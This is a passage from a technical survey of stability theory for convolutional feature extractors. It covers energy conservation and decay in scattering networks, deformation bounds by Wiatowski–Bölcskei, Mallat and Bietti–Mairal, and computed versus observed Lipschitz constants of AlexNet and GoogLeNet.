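Wiatowski, Grohs and Bölcskei rule out a non-trivial null set by proving energy conservation, meaning that the energy of the features lies between two fixed positive multiples of the signal's energy. Their theorem covers networks that use the modulus and no pooling. The filters may differ from layer to layer, but all except the output filter must meet two conditions. They must be zero in some fixed range around frequency zero, called the spectral gap, and each must be one-sided. For sound, a one-sided filter passes only positive or only negative frequencies. For images, the frequencies it passes must fit into one quadrant, which may be rotated. Many wavelets meet both conditions, as do learned filters if the training method enforces them.

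These conditions make the output filter pass low frequencies, since no other filter covers the gap. As in the scattering transform, the modulus then moves energy to low frequencies layer by layer, and the output filter collects it. If the filters of each layer preserve energy exactly and W_N(f) goes to zero, the features of the infinitely deep network contain all the signal's energy.

Getter (2026), in *Universal admissibility for scattering transforms*, showed that most of these conditions are unnecessary. If all layers use the same energy-preserving filters, with the modulus and no pooling, the scattering transform preserves the norm whenever the output filter is nonzero at frequency zero. This holds for any energy-preserving wavelet family with a proper averaging filter, in any dimension. It settles the question that Mallat's theorem left open for images, where nobody had found a wavelet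 that satisfied his condition.

Getter's proof uses the fact that deep layers cannot be more sensitive to shifts than the input. A sufficiently small shift barely changes f, so it barely changes any layer's maps taken as a whole. If these maps kept a fixed amount of energy at every depth, they would have to overlap strongly with slightly shifted copies of themselves. They are also non-negative after the modulus, so their values cannot cancel in an average, and the output filter would collect at least some fixed amount of energy from each layer. Over infinitely many layers this would add up to infinite energy, which is impossible because the signal's energy is finite. The argument fails in the counterexample with the zero features because the output filter there is zero at frequency zero.

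The modulus is important here because it moves energy to low frequencies. The rectifier does not do this in the same way, and Wiatowski, Grohs and Bölcskei leave open whether energy conservation holds for it. The rectifier also discards the energy in a map's negative values, so if they hold half of the map's energy, only half survives.

### How many layers it takes

How fast W_N(f) falls depends on the filters and on the smoothness of the signal. Wiatowski, Grohs and Bölcskei prove exponential decay for two families of filters on one-dimensional signals. With wavelets whose bands reach from half to twice their centre frequency, the energy of moderately smooth signals falls at least as fast as a constant multiple of (3/5)^N. With Weyl–Heisenberg filters, which all have the same bandwidth, the factor is 2/3 instead of 3/5. Less smooth signals have slower rates. For general filters that satisfy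 the two conditions, the proven decay is only polynomial, at best of order 1/N.

They use these rates to calculate how many layers are certain to collect a given share of the energy. The first three columns of numbers below are their results for signals whose highest frequency equals the edge of the spectral gap. The last column applies their formula to signals with frequencies up to 100 times higher.

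| Filters | 50% | 95% | 99% | 95%, 100 times the bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelets | 3 | 8 | 11 | 17 |
| Weyl–Heisenberg | 4 | 10 | 14 | 21 |
| General | 3 | 39 | 199 | 3,949 |

The published layer counts can overestimate the depth needed. If all of a signal's frequencies lie inside the gap, only the output filter passes it, so layer 0 already captures 100% of its energy. For such a signal, the formula still gives 8 to 39 layers, though none are needed beyond layer 0.

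The bound is much looser for images. In two dimensions, the polynomial rate for general filters is at best N^(−0.21), so halving the bound takes about 28 times as many layers. With the published table's settings, the formula requires more than a billion layers to collect 95% of the energy. Mallat, however, observed that little energy remains in images after three layers of wavelets.

Getter's newer bound on the energy is better. It decays as N^(−2 min{s,1}/d), where s measures how quickly the signal's high frequencies fade. Simple models of images with sharp edges have s just below 1/2, which gives a rate close to N^(−1/2) in two dimensions. At that rate, halving the bound takes about four times as many layers. Getter does not give the constant, so the bound cannot be used to calculate how many layers are needed.

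Energy does not always decay exponentially with depth, even for very smooth signals. Getter constructs one-dimensional filters and a smooth, band-limited signal for which the energy falls more slowly than any exponential. One filter selects a long block of neighbouring frequencies. The modulus of its output has nearly all its energy in a middle range of frequencies, which another filter passes unchanged, so the modulus can go through many layers before the output filter collects much of that energy. The energy from longer blocks persists through more layers, and the network contains filters for longer and longer blocks.

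Energy can also decay slowly with ordinary wavelets, but the known examples are rough signals. Führ and Getter (2024), in *Energy Propagation in Scattering Convolution Networks Can Be Arbitrarily Slow*, prove that for any chosen rate, however slow, every signal has others arbitrarily close to it whose energy decays more slowly. They also show that the mixed norm in Mallat's stability theorem is infinite for some signals arbitrarily close to any given one. For wavelets with a limited frequency band, the norm is finite in any dimension if the signal's high frequencies satisfy a mild condition.

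For finite signals, such as those on a computer, energy decays exponentially with depth under mild conditions. Getter (2025), in *Digital implementations of deep feature extractors are intrinsically informative*, proves that if the output filter passes a constant signal at full strength, each layer after the first passes on at most a fraction 1 − 1/G of its energy, where G is the number of pixels. The worst case is a map with a single nonzero pixel. No non-negative map with the same energy has a smaller average, but this average still contains 1/G of the energy.

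The guaranteed exponential decay in energy can be slow. For a 16-by-16-pixel image, G is 256, and it takes about 177 layers to guarantee that half the energy is lost. The guarantee improves if the filters leave a spectral gap and each passes only a few frequencies. If none passes more than 16, about 11 layers are enough to guarantee the same loss.

### Trading depth for narrow filters

Narrower filters make the energy leave the network faster. Wiatowski, Grohs and Bölcskei (2017), in *Topology Reduction in Deep Convolutional Feature Extraction Networks*, study one-dimensional wavelets whose bands reach from 1/r to r times their centre frequency, again with the modulus and no pooling. For moderately smooth signals, the energy bound then falls in each layer by a factor of

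a = (r² + 1) / (r² − 1).

This equals the earlier 5/3 when r = 2 and rises to 10.5 when r = 1.1. By making r small enough for a given signal, a designer can collect any share of the energy below 100% with any number of layers, even one.

A narrow band produces a slowly varying envelope. The modulus moves the band to low frequencies, and if the band is narrow enough, nearly all of it fits into the spectral gap. For r = 1.2, Wiatowski and colleagues estimate that each layer shrinks the bandwidth of the maps to 44% of its previous value. A signal whose bandwidth is 100 times the gap would then have almost nothing left to pass on after six layers. The estimate relies on the modulus roughly doubling the bandwidth, which they observed numerically but have not proved.

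A very shallow network needs very many filters. To guarantee 99% of the energy with one layer after the input, the formula requires a to be at least 200, so r can be at most about 1.005. Covering frequencies from 100 to 1,000 then takes about 460 filters, and the negative frequencies need as many again.

Such filters also lack the property that made wavelets stable to deformations. With r = 1.005, each band is only about 1% as wide as its centre frequency, so stretching a signal by 1% can move a frequency from one edge of a band to the other. The features then respond to a small stretch much as the Fourier modulus does. A single layer of these filters captures nearly all the energy, but its features are of little use for recognizing stretched signals.

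### Pooling slows the decay

The theorems on energy conservation and decay leave out pooling, which vertical invariance needs. Wiatowski and colleagues remark, without a written proof, that if every layer squeezes its maps by the same factor S, the decay factor drops from 5/3 to 5/(3S) for their wavelets and from 3/2 to 3/(2S) for Weyl–Heisenberg filters. Squeezing a map multiplies all its frequencies by S, which partly undoes the modulus's shift towards low frequencies.

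The decay stays exponential only if S is smaller than the original decay factor. The usual pooling factor of 2 is too large for both families, so the remark does not apply to the example in which a shift of 8 units shrank to a quarter of a unit at layer 5.

Within the permitted range, depth has to reduce both shifts and the energy bound. Over ten layers with wavelets, the two reduction factors multiply to (5/3)^10, or about 165. With S = 1.1, shifts shrink by a factor of 2.6 and the energy bound by a factor of 64. With S = 1.3, these factors are 14 and 12.

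Fast energy decay also has a drawback in a network with vertical invariance, because it leaves little energy for the deeper, more invariant features. In a network that conserves energy exactly, the features from layer N onwards contain the energy W_N(f), and the shallower features contain the rest. With S = 1.3, a shift has shrunk by a factor of only 2.2 by layer 3. If 95% of the energy has left by then, it is in features that still change strongly when the input shifts, and a classifier that uses only the deeper layers has only the remaining 5% available. Mallat's transform does not have this problem, because it averages over the full window 2^J even in its first layers.

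## What Wiatowski and Bölcskei's deformation bound proves

Pooling makes deep features less sensitive to shifts, but slanting a digit does more than shift it. For other deformations, Wiatowski and Bölcskei prove a separate bound, Theorem 2, which holds for every network that satisfies their admissibility condition, whatever its filters and depth. The bound hardly depends on the network, which makes the theorem very general but limits what it can show.

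### From the signal to the features

Theorem 2 allows slightly more than a displacement field. The deformed signal is

f̃(x) = e^(2πiω(x)) f(x − τ(x)),

where ω(x) is a real number attached to each position x, not a frequency. It rotates the phase of the signal, and ω(x) = 0.01 means a hundredth of a full turn. Wiatowski and Bölcskei include it to cover signals that have picked up an unwanted modulation. With ω = 0, the deformed signal is just L_τ f.

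The original signal must be band-limited, which means that it contains no frequencies above some limit R, its bandwidth. Here R counts cycles per unit of length, so the shortest wavelength in the signal is 1/R. If τ is differentiable and no entry of its gradient matrix exceeds 1/(2d), then

‖Φ(f̃) − Φ(f)‖ ≤ C (R‖τ‖∞ + ‖ω‖∞) ‖f‖,

with the same constant C for all admissible networks.

An admissible network is nonexpansive, so the features change by at most ‖f̃ − f‖. The rest of the proof does not involve the network and shows that the deformation changes the signal itself by no more than the right-hand side of the bound.

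A short calculation does this. Take ω = 0 and follow the point at which we read f as it slides from x to x − τ(x). The value changes by at most the length of the path times the average slope along it:

|f(x − τ(x)) − f(x)| ≤ ‖τ‖∞ ∫₀¹ |∇f(x − λτ(x))| dλ.

For each λ, the integrand is a deformed copy of |∇f|. The limit on the gradient of τ ensures that a deformation at most doubles the energy of a signal, so this copy has norm at most √2 ‖∇f‖. Differentiation multiplies each frequency component by 2π times its frequency, which gives ‖∇f‖ ≤ 2πR‖f‖. Together,

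‖L_τ f − f‖ ≤ √2 ‖τ‖∞ ‖∇f‖ ≤ 2√2 π R ‖τ‖∞ ‖f‖.

Rotating the phase adds at most 2π‖ω‖∞‖f‖. The theorem therefore holds with C = 2√2 π, or about 8.9.

Wiatowski and Bölcskei give a longer proof. They write f as a convolution of itself with a smooth function γ whose Fourier transform equals 1 up to frequency R. The difference f̃ − f is then an integral of f against a kernel k(x, u), which compares a displaced copy of γ with the original. Schur's lemma limits the effect of such an integral if the integrals of |k| over u for fixed x and over x for fixed u are both bounded. Both are at most a multiple of R‖τ‖∞ + ‖ω‖∞. The integral over x needs a change of variables, which introduces a factor of 2 and is the only part of this estimate that uses the gradient limit. Their constant is at least 4π ≈ 12.6, because the integral of |γ| cannot be less than 1.

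C must be at least 2π ≈ 6.3. A small shift by c changes a wave with frequency close to R by almost 2πR|c| times its norm, and an admissible network can copy such a wave into its features unchanged if its first output filter passes all frequencies up to R. The smallest possible C therefore lies between 6.3 and 8.9.

Whatever the deformation, the two feature vectors are at most (1 + √2)‖f‖ ≈ 2.4‖f‖ apart, because their norms cannot exceed those of the two signals. With C = 8.9, Theorem 2 gives a smaller bound only if R‖τ‖∞ is below 0.27, which means that no point moves further than about a quarter of the shortest wavelength. On a pixel grid, where R is about half a cycle per pixel, this limit is roughly half a pixel. The top of the slanted digit described at the beginning moves two pixels, so the theorem gives a smaller bound for that digit only if the image contains no wavelengths shorter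 than about 7 pixels.

The bound is looser than necessary because it uses the bandwidth R. The intermediate bound √2 ‖τ‖∞ ‖∇f‖ uses ‖∇f‖ instead, which equals 2π‖f‖ times the signal's energy-weighted root-mean-square frequency. If an image has frequencies up to 0.5 cycles per pixel but a root-mean-square frequency of 0.1, the intermediate bound is five times smaller than the bound with R.

### Signals with edges

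The same reasoning works for other kinds of signals. Wiatowski and Bölcskei call a class of signals deformation-insensitive if there are positive constants C, α and β such that

‖f̃ − f‖ ≤ C (‖τ‖∞^α + ‖ω‖∞^β)

for every signal in the class and every deformation within the gradient limit. A bound of this kind for the signals immediately gives the same bound for the features of every admissible network. They call this approach decoupling, because it separates the study of the signals from that of the network. Band-limited signals with bandwidth R and norm at most 1 form such a class, with α = β = 1.

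Most photographs do not fit this class well. Wiatowski and Bölcskei point out that natural images often have sharp edges, so they are not band-limited, or have so large a bandwidth that the bound is effectively void. Grohs and colleagues therefore extended the result to cartoon functions in 2016. A cartoon function has the form

f = f₁ + 1_B f₂,

where f₁ is a smooth background, B is a region with a smooth outline, 1_B equals 1 inside B and 0 outside, and f₂ is the smooth shading that the region adds. A number K limits the length of the outline, the size of f₂ and the slopes of both smooth parts. If no point moves by half a unit or more, the features of an admissible network change by at most C_K ‖τ‖∞^(1/2), where C_K depends on K but not on the network.

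The exponent 1/2 comes from the outline. If no point moves further than t, only points within t of the outline can take their new value from the other side of it. These points form a strip of area about 2tP, where P is the length of the outline. If the brightness jumps by b at the outline, the squared difference over the strip adds up to at most about 2tPb², so the strip contributes at most about b√(2tP) to the L² distance between the original and deformed images. The smooth parts change only in proportion to t, which is much less when t is small.

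The exponent cannot be larger, because a shift by s changes the indicator function of [−1, 1] by √(2s). A bound of the form C s would require C ≥ √(2/s), which is 141 for s = 0.0001 and grows without limit as s shrinks. A bright disc with a radius of 10 pixels changes by about 36% of its norm when it moves by one pixel, and by 18% when it moves by a quarter of a pixel.

Grohs and colleagues also treat Lipschitz functions, whose slope stays below a fixed limit, and for these the exponent is 1. Suppose the right side of the bar from the first section fades from 1 to 0 over a distance of 0.1 instead of ending in a sharp edge. Moving this ramp by 0.01 changes the signal by about 0.03, compared with 0.1 for the sharp edge. The advantage disappears once the displacement exceeds the width of the ramp. An edge that spreads over one pixel therefore follows the linear rule for displacements well below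 a pixel and the square-root rule for displacements of several pixels.

### Testing the bound on the identity map

The identity map Φ(f) = f satisfies Theorem 2 with the same constant, since the second half of the proof is about the identity map. So does the Fourier modulus, which is nonexpansive but violates Mallat's stability condition for every finite constant. The map that sends every signal to zero also satisfies the theorem.

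Wiatowski and Bölcskei write that their bound applies to "all Lipschitz-continuous (linear or non-linear) mappings", not just convolutional networks, and regard this as a sign of its generality. Bietti and Mairal object that the bound does not "improve on the inherent stability properties of the considered signal".

The objection is correct, and a better proof would not remove it. Some admissible networks pass band-limited signals on almost unchanged, so a bound that holds for all admissible networks must allow as much change as the deformation causes in the raw signal. Improving the bound requires further assumptions about the filters, such as the assumption in Mallat's theorem that they are wavelets.

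The best reply is that learned filters rarely satisfy such assumptions. Training can produce almost any filter, and Theorem 2 requires only a limit on each layer's gain. Wiatowski and Bölcskei conclude that the network's structure limits its sensitivity to deformations, provided that the signals themselves are not too sensitive. If each of ten layers could double the distance between two signals, a deformation that changes an image by 1% of its norm might change the features by ten times that norm. In an admissible network, the features change by less than 1% of the image's norm.

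As with Theorem 1, however, the guarantee is weaker for the original network if normalising the filters has shrunk the features.

### Displacement, bandwidth and window width

Wiatowski and Bölcskei call their result a deformation sensitivity bound and Mallat's a deformation stability bound, because the derivatives of τ appear in Mallat's bound, while their bound only requires the derivatives to satisfy a condition. For a scattering transform with paths shorter than m, Mallat's bound is C m‖f‖K(τ), where K(τ) consists of the displacement divided by the window width 2^J, a gradient term and a second-derivative term.

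Leaving out the second derivative can be an advantage. The ripple τ(x) = 0.001 sin(100x) moves no point by more than 0.001, so R‖τ‖∞ is only 0.001R. The gradient and second-derivative terms of K(τ) came to about 0.18 for this ripple, even with a favourable unit of length. Constants aside, Theorem 2 therefore gives the smaller bound for signals with bandwidth R below about 180.

For translations, Mallat's bound has the advantage. Theorem 2 gives the same bound for a 2-pixel shift as for any other deformation that moves points by up to 2 pixels, even though the shift has zero gradient. Mallat's bound is also nonzero for a shift when the window is finite, but it shrinks as the window widens, and the network's designer can choose the window. Theorem 2's bound depends instead on the signal's bandwidth, which the designer doesn't control.

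In deep layers, Wiatowski and Bölcskei's two theorems together partly solve this problem. Write the displacement as τ(x) = c + τ′(x), where c is a typical shift and τ′ is the remainder. Theorem 1 bounds the effect of c, and the argument for Theorem 2 bounds the effect of τ′. By the triangle inequality, the features of layer n change by at most

(2√2 π|c|K / (S₁ ⋯ S_n) + C R ‖τ′‖∞) ‖f‖,

where K is the constant from Theorem 1. Suppose a digit moves 30 pixels to the right while its top slants by another 2 pixels. With c = 31 pixels, the remainder is at most 1 pixel, and five poolings by a factor of 2 reduce the shift to less than a pixel. A pure shift now costs little in deep layers, but for a sharp image even the remaining pixel of displacement makes the bound void. The factor R is still there.

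The two bounds grow differently under a uniform stretch. Stretching a signal by 1% over a region of radius 10 moves its points by up to 0.1. For a signal with R = 100, the factor R‖τ‖∞ in Wiatowski and Bölcskei's bound is 10. With J = 5, the displacement term of Mallat's bound is 0.1/32 ≈ 0.003. The displacements at the two ends of the region differ by 0.2, so the gradient term is 0.01 · log(0.2/0.01) ≈ 0.03. The second derivative is zero if we ignore the edge of the region.

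| 1% stretch, J = 5 | R‖τ‖∞ | K(τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Radius 10, R = 100 | 10 | 0.033 |
| Radius 10, R = 200 | 20 | 0.033 |
| Radius 100, R = 100 | 100 | 0.084 |
| Radius 10, R = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.033 |

Doubling the bandwidth doubles the sensitivity bound and leaves the stability bound unchanged. Enlarging the region tenfold increases the sensitivity bound tenfold and the stability bound by a factor of about 2.5. In the last row, the signal varies so slowly that the stretch hardly changes it, and the sensitivity bound is the smaller of the two.

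These numbers omit the theorems' constants, which neither theorem gives a value for. The constant in Theorem 2 cannot be below 6.3, so the bound in the first row is at least 63‖f‖, which is certainly uninformative. Mallat's bound with m = 4 is about 0.13C‖f‖, which is informative only if C is below about 15. The table therefore shows only that his bound does not get worse as the signal's frequency rises, not that it is useful for this stretch.

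Wiatowski and Bölcskei quote Mallat's stability bound with the factor J in place of the logarithm, and remark that the bound goes to infinity as the window widens. In the example, this form would give 0.053 instead of 0.033. The growth comes from the form they quote, because Mallat's theorem contains the logarithm, which does not depend on J. He mentions the factor max(J, 1) only as a possible replacement.

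### Which signals each theorem covers

Wiatowski and Bölcskei object to the requirement in Mallat's theorem that a signal have a finite mixed norm, because they consider this difficult to prove. Whether the norm is finite also depends on the wavelet and the non-linearity, so the theorem may cover different signals for different networks. Whether a signal is band-limited does not depend on the network.

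The objection applies to the most general statement of the theorem, which allows infinitely many layers, because some signals have an infinite mixed norm. It doesn't affect the theorem's practical use, because any network that runs on a computer has finitely many layers, and the version for short paths covers every signal of finite energy.

Theorem 2 has to restrict the signals because limiting the network's depth would not make the bound hold for all of them. Even in a network that only copies its input, a fixed displacement can change a high-frequency signal by as much as the signal's norm.

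### Rough and random displacements

All these bounds require a smooth displacement field, but errors in pixel positions may not be smooth, and an attacker who moves pixels to fool a classifier does not have to limit the field's gradient. In *On the Stability of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Nicola and Trapasso (2021) use decoupling for displacement fields that need only be bounded, so neighbouring points may move in unrelated directions.

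Their signals have a fixed resolution s. They consist of copies of one bump of width about s, placed on a grid with spacing s and multiplied by arbitrary heights. Depending on the bump, these can be splines or band-limited functions, with 1/s in the role of the bandwidth. For any network with Lipschitz constant Lip(Φ), the features change by at most

C Lip(Φ) (‖τ‖∞/s) ‖f‖ if ‖τ‖∞ ≤ s,

C Lip(Φ) (‖τ‖∞/s)^(d/2) ‖f‖ if ‖τ‖∞ ≥ s.

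For small displacements, this recovers Theorem 2 for ω = 0 without a condition on the gradient. It also covers trained networks with Lip(Φ) > 1, but applying it to them requires an estimate of Lip(Φ), and finding good estimates is a research problem.

The gradient limit prevented a deformation from greatly increasing a signal's energy. Without it, a displacement field of size r can, in the worst case, replace |f| at every point with its largest value within distance r. Nicola and Trapasso therefore measure the signal by the norm of these local maxima. A signal with resolution s has no spikes much narrower than s, so this norm is at most a fixed multiple of ‖f‖ when r ≤ s.

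For larger displacements, the energy can grow considerably. If f is a triangular bump on [−1, 1] with height 1, and τ(x) = x for |x| < 100, then the deformed function equals f(0) = 1 throughout this interval. The bump becomes a plateau 200 units wide, with a norm about 17 times as large, so a representation that preserves the norm must change by at least 16‖f‖. This also shows why f must be continuous, since the whole plateau depends on the value of f at a single point.

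Even displacements comparable to the resolution can be harmful. Suppose a signal alternates between 1 and −1 on intervals of length s. Moving the reading point by s only where the signal is −1 turns it into a constant. In a scattering transform, the original signal's energy passes through wavelets tuned to the alternation, whereas the constant goes straight to the averaging filter. The two feature vectors hardly overlap, so they are about as far apart as those of unrelated signals.

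Nicola and Trapasso prove that their growth rates are the best possible even for wavelet scattering networks. So for rough displacements, a bound that only reflects the stability of the raw signal is about as good as one can expect. The advantage of wavelets depends on how smooth the deformation is.

They extend the result to signals without a fixed resolution by summing the norms of a signal's components at all scales, each weighted by its frequency to the power d/2. If this sum is finite, the features change by at most a multiple of ‖τ‖∞^(d/2) in one and two dimensions. For images, this bound is proportional to the maximum displacement. The sum is infinite for an image with a sharp edge, so such images still need the result for cartoon functions.

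Random displacements can be unbounded, for example when each pixel's position has a Gaussian error, and a bound in terms of ‖τ‖∞ is then useless. Nicola and Trapasso assume that the length of the displacement has the same distribution at every point. For images with a finite weighted sum, the mean squared change in the features is then at most proportional to the mean squared displacement, no matter how the errors at different points depend on one another.

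### Networks built on chirps

Decoupling also makes it easy to extend the bounds to new architectures. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Based on the Special Affine Fourier Transform*, Ramakrishnan and Varrier (2026) replace ordinary convolution with one suited to a transform from optics. The ordinary Fourier transform and the Fresnel transform, which describes how light spreads, are special cases of this transform. Up to constants, the new convolution multiplies the signal and the filter by a chirp (a wave whose frequency grows with distance from the origin), convolves the two products and then removes the chirp.

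A condition similar to admissibility again makes the network nonexpansive, so the bound for cartoon functions carries over with the same exponent of 1/2. Ramakrishnan and Varrier refer to the earlier proof.

Their counterpart to the bound for band-limited signals shows the limits of this method. A signal that is band-limited in the new sense is an ordinary band-limited signal multiplied by a chirp, so it can oscillate arbitrarily fast far from the origin. For example, if the chirp e^(−πix²) is multiplied by a smooth bump of width 1 centred at x = 50, shifting the resulting signal by 0.01 rotates its phase by about half a turn. This reverses the signal's sign and changes it by about twice its norm. The same shift has little effect when the bump is centred near the origin.

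Ramakrishnan and Varrier therefore multiply the deformed signal by a phase factor that cancels this rotation, and prove that the corrected signal differs from the original by at most C‖τ‖∞‖f‖. The correction depends on τ, which a recognition system does not have. They also state a bound, without the correction, on the change in layer k's features as k goes to infinity. This limit is zero for any deformation, because the total energy of the features across all layers is finite, so the energy in layer k must go to zero.

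## Guarantees that depend on architecture and learned weights

Wiatowski and Bölcskei's deformation bound is the same for every admissible network, so it cannot explain why one architecture is more stable than another. Mallat's theorem gives a stronger guarantee, but only for wavelets. Bietti and Mairal prove a bound that allows learned filters and depends on the patch size at each layer, the width of the pooling and the magnitude of the learned weights.

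### Patches, kernels and pooling

Each layer of their representation first collects the patch around every position in the incoming map. A 3-by-3 patch of a colour image, for example, contains 27 numbers. The layer then maps each patch to a much longer feature vector, using the same mapping everywhere. Finally, it averages these vectors over neighbouring positions with a Gaussian filter, which has width σ_k in layer k. The next layer takes its patches from the resulting map.

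The mapping comes from a kernel K(z, z′), which measures the similarity of two patches and equals the inner product of their feature vectors φ(z) and φ(z′). The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of K consists of all functions of the form ⟨w, φ(z)⟩, and each function's norm is the length of the shortest weight vector w that produces it.

For patches of norm 1, one of Bietti and Mairal's kernels is K(z, z′) = e^(−‖z−z′‖²/2). Its feature map preserves the norm of every patch and never increases the distance between two patches. Two patches of norm 1 at distance 0.1 have feature vectors almost exactly 0.1 apart, while two perpendicular ones, at distance 1.41, have feature vectors 1.12 apart.

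This representation contains no learned weights. The weights appear instead in the functions of its RKHS, which include convolutional networks. The RKHS contains functions that apply a filter to a patch and then a sufficiently smooth non-linearity, such as a rounded version of the rectifier. By combining these functions layer by layer, Bietti and Mairal show that the output of any such network is a linear function of Φ(f), whatever its filters are.

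### Patch size and depth

For deformations with ‖∇τ‖∞ ≤ 1/2, their theorem has the form

‖Φ(L_τ f) − Φ(f)‖ ≤ (C₁‖∇τ‖∞ + C₂‖τ‖∞) ‖f‖.

C₂ is a constant divided by σ_n, the pooling width of the last layer. If each layer pools three times as widely as the one before, four layers make C₂ 81 times smaller. C₁ is proportional to n + 1, where n is the number of layers. Bietti and Mairal find that C₁ also grows as κ^(d+1) in dimension d, where κ, the relative patch size, is the distance from a patch's centre to its edge divided by the pooling width of the previous layer.

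Each layer adds one error, as in Mallat's proof. Here the errors come only from pooling and collecting patches, because the kernel mapping treats each position separately.

Suppose the previous layer pools over a width of 4 pixels and the patches reach 12 pixels from their centre, so κ = 3. Under a deformation with gradient 0.01, the edge of a patch moves by at most 0.12 pixels relative to its centre. The pooled map varies over distances of about 4 pixels, so it hardly changes over 0.12 pixels. Without this pooling, the patches could contain stripes so fine that a shift of 0.12 pixels would change them substantially. Pooling between layers therefore protects against deformations, while the last pooling step provides most of the invariance to shifts.

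In two dimensions, C₁ grows as κ³, so enlarging the patches from κ = 3 to κ = 7 multiplies it by (7/3)³ ≈ 12.7. Larger patches let a network lower the resolution faster and use fewer layers. To reduce the resolution at least 49-fold, a network that subsamples by 7 needs two layers, and one that subsamples by 3 needs four. The factor n + 1 is then 3 for the first network and 5 for the second, so the bound is still about 7.6 times as high with the larger patches. Bietti and Mairal conclude that deep networks with small patches are more stable, and note that modern networks use 3-by-3 filters.

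The true advantage of small patches is probably much less than in the bound, because the power κ^(d+1) comes from a rough step in the proof. In the example, the error grew only in proportion to κ, and a short argument shows that it grows no faster in general. Reading the patch entry at offset c from the centre before or after the deformation gives two versions of the pooled map, whose displacements differ by at most |c|‖∇τ‖∞ ≤ κσ‖∇τ‖∞. After Gaussian pooling over a width σ, the gradient of the map has norm at most 0.61‖f‖/σ, so the two versions differ by at most a constant times κ‖∇τ‖∞‖f‖. Bietti and Mairal get the higher power because they replace the slope of the Gaussian by its maximum throughout a ball whose radius grows with κ. With linear growth, the large patches raise the bound by a factor of at most 7/3 · 3/5 = 1.4 instead of 7.6.

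The theorem also assumes that the input has a finite resolution, like an image from a camera. Doubling that resolution requires about 0.6 more layers at κ = 3, which raises n + 1 from 5 to about 5.6. The same change doubles Wiatowski and Bölcskei's bound and leaves Mallat's unchanged.

Bietti and Mairal tested a two-layer version by comparing a handwritten 5 with deformed copies and with other digits. The distance between features grew almost in proportion to the size of the deformation. Stronger subsampling in the last layer reduced the additional effect of shifts, and larger patches made the features less stable. Other people's 5s were further from the original than the deformed copies were, and images of all digits together were further still.

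The bound also extends to rotations. If the representation retains orientation through all its layers and averages over angles only at the end, it is fully rotation invariant, and the constants C₁ and C₂ stay the same. Stability to deformations therefore gives no reason to discard orientation early, and King and colleagues report that doing so often harms accuracy.

### Recovering the signal

A network can pool after every layer without losing fine detail. Bietti and Mairal prove that each map determines the previous one as long as the subsampling factor does not exceed the patch size.

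The proof uses the fact that the RKHS contains every linear function of a patch, including the function that returns a single entry. Suppose the patches are 3 pixels wide and the layer keeps every third position. The feature vector at each kept position then determines the pooled values at three neighbouring pixels, and together these triples cover the whole line. If the layer kept only every fourth position, one pixel in four would be missing. Once all pooled values are known, dividing their Fourier transform by that of the Gaussian undoes the pooling.

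That last division is as unstable as undoing any other Gaussian blur. In the digit experiments, the pooling width was the subsampling factor divided by √2. With a factor of 2, pooling reduces the finest stripes on a pixel grid to about a ten-thousandth of their amplitude. Bietti and Mairal acknowledge that the recovery can be unstable, but they also show that the features keep at least as much energy as the signal would have after the pooling steps alone. For photographs, whose energy lies mostly in low frequencies, this can be a substantial part of the original energy.

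The full feature vectors can have infinitely many entries, so a practical version, the convolutional kernel network, projects them onto a limited number of dimensions. The projection preserves the stability bound but loses information about the signal.

### From the representation to a trained network

Let F be a trained network in the RKHS, with a single number F(f) as its output for the signal f. Because F is linear in the features,

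|F(f) − F(h)| ≤ ‖F‖ · ‖Φ(f) − Φ(h)‖

for all signals f and h. Setting h = L_τ f and inserting the stability theorem bounds the change in the output by ‖F‖ times the bound for the features. Training cannot change Φ, so its whole effect on the guarantee is in the norm ‖F‖.

The same norm limits how much the error rate can rise on new images. Bietti and Mairal use a standard result that bounds the gap between training and test error by a term proportional to ‖F‖/(γ√N) plus a small term, where γ is the required margin and N is the number of training images. If the norm doubles, keeping the first term the same requires four times as many images. The large weights needed to separate slight deformations of one image therefore weaken the guarantees for both stability and learning.

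The ordinary rectifier is not smooth enough for the RKHS. For networks that use it, Bietti and Mairal prove a bound on the output directly:

|F(L_τ f) − F(f)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_n‖ · (C₁‖∇τ‖∞ + C₂‖τ‖∞) ‖f‖.

Here w contains the weights of the final linear layer, and ‖W_k‖ is the spectral norm of layer k, the largest factor by which its filters can stretch a patch. Ten layers with spectral norm 2 multiply the bound by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With spectral norm 1.1 the factor is about 2.6, and with spectral norm 1 the layers leave the bound unchanged. Ordinary training does not keep these norms small.

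### Computed bounds and observed sensitivity

The product of the spectral norms can greatly exceed the network's true Lipschitz constant. If one layer doubles one feature and halves another, and the next layer does the reverse, the product is 4, but the two layers together change nothing, so the true constant is 1. *LiST* (2026) notes that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient for all networks.

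The Lipschitz constant obtained for a network also depends on how the bounds for its layers are combined. *Lipschitz Properties for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Balan, Singh and Zou, 2017) derives a constant from the frame bounds of the layers, without requiring normalised filters. The paper tests this on a small scattering transform with 40 outputs. Bounding each output separately and adding the squares gives a Lipschitz constant of √40 ≈ 6.3, while the paper's formula gives the exact value, 1.

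Even carefully computed Lipschitz bounds for trained networks are much larger than the values measured on images. Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied the convolutional layers of AlexNet and GoogLeNet, both trained on ImageNet. They compared the computed bound with the largest ratio of feature distance to image distance among a million random pairs of photographs.

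| | AlexNet | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Computed Lipschitz bound | 2,510 | 9.67 trillion |
| Largest observed ratio | 0.0073 | 0.048 |
| Largest observed ratio without rectifiers | 0.091 | 1,100 |

Zou and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. First, a layer may never output the pattern that the next layer amplifies most. Second, rectifiers and max-pooling tend to bring signals closer together. The last row supports the second reason, since removing the rectifiers raised the ratio 12-fold for AlexNet and about 23,000-fold for GoogLeNet.

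But random pairs of photographs are a poor test of stability, because they usually show different things and a good representation should separate them. Zou and colleagues therefore also computed how much AlexNet's features change under the worst tiny perturbation of a photograph. Among 500 photographs, the largest change was 1.44 times the size of the perturbation. This is far below the bound of 2,510, but almost 200 times the largest ratio for pairs of photographs. Relative to its size, the worst tiny perturbation can therefore change the features far more than replacing the whole photograph does.

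The ratio of 1.44 applies only to extremely small perturbations and drops quickly as they grow. But in 50 test images, moving along the same direction by about 1% of the image's norm still changed AlexNet's answer.

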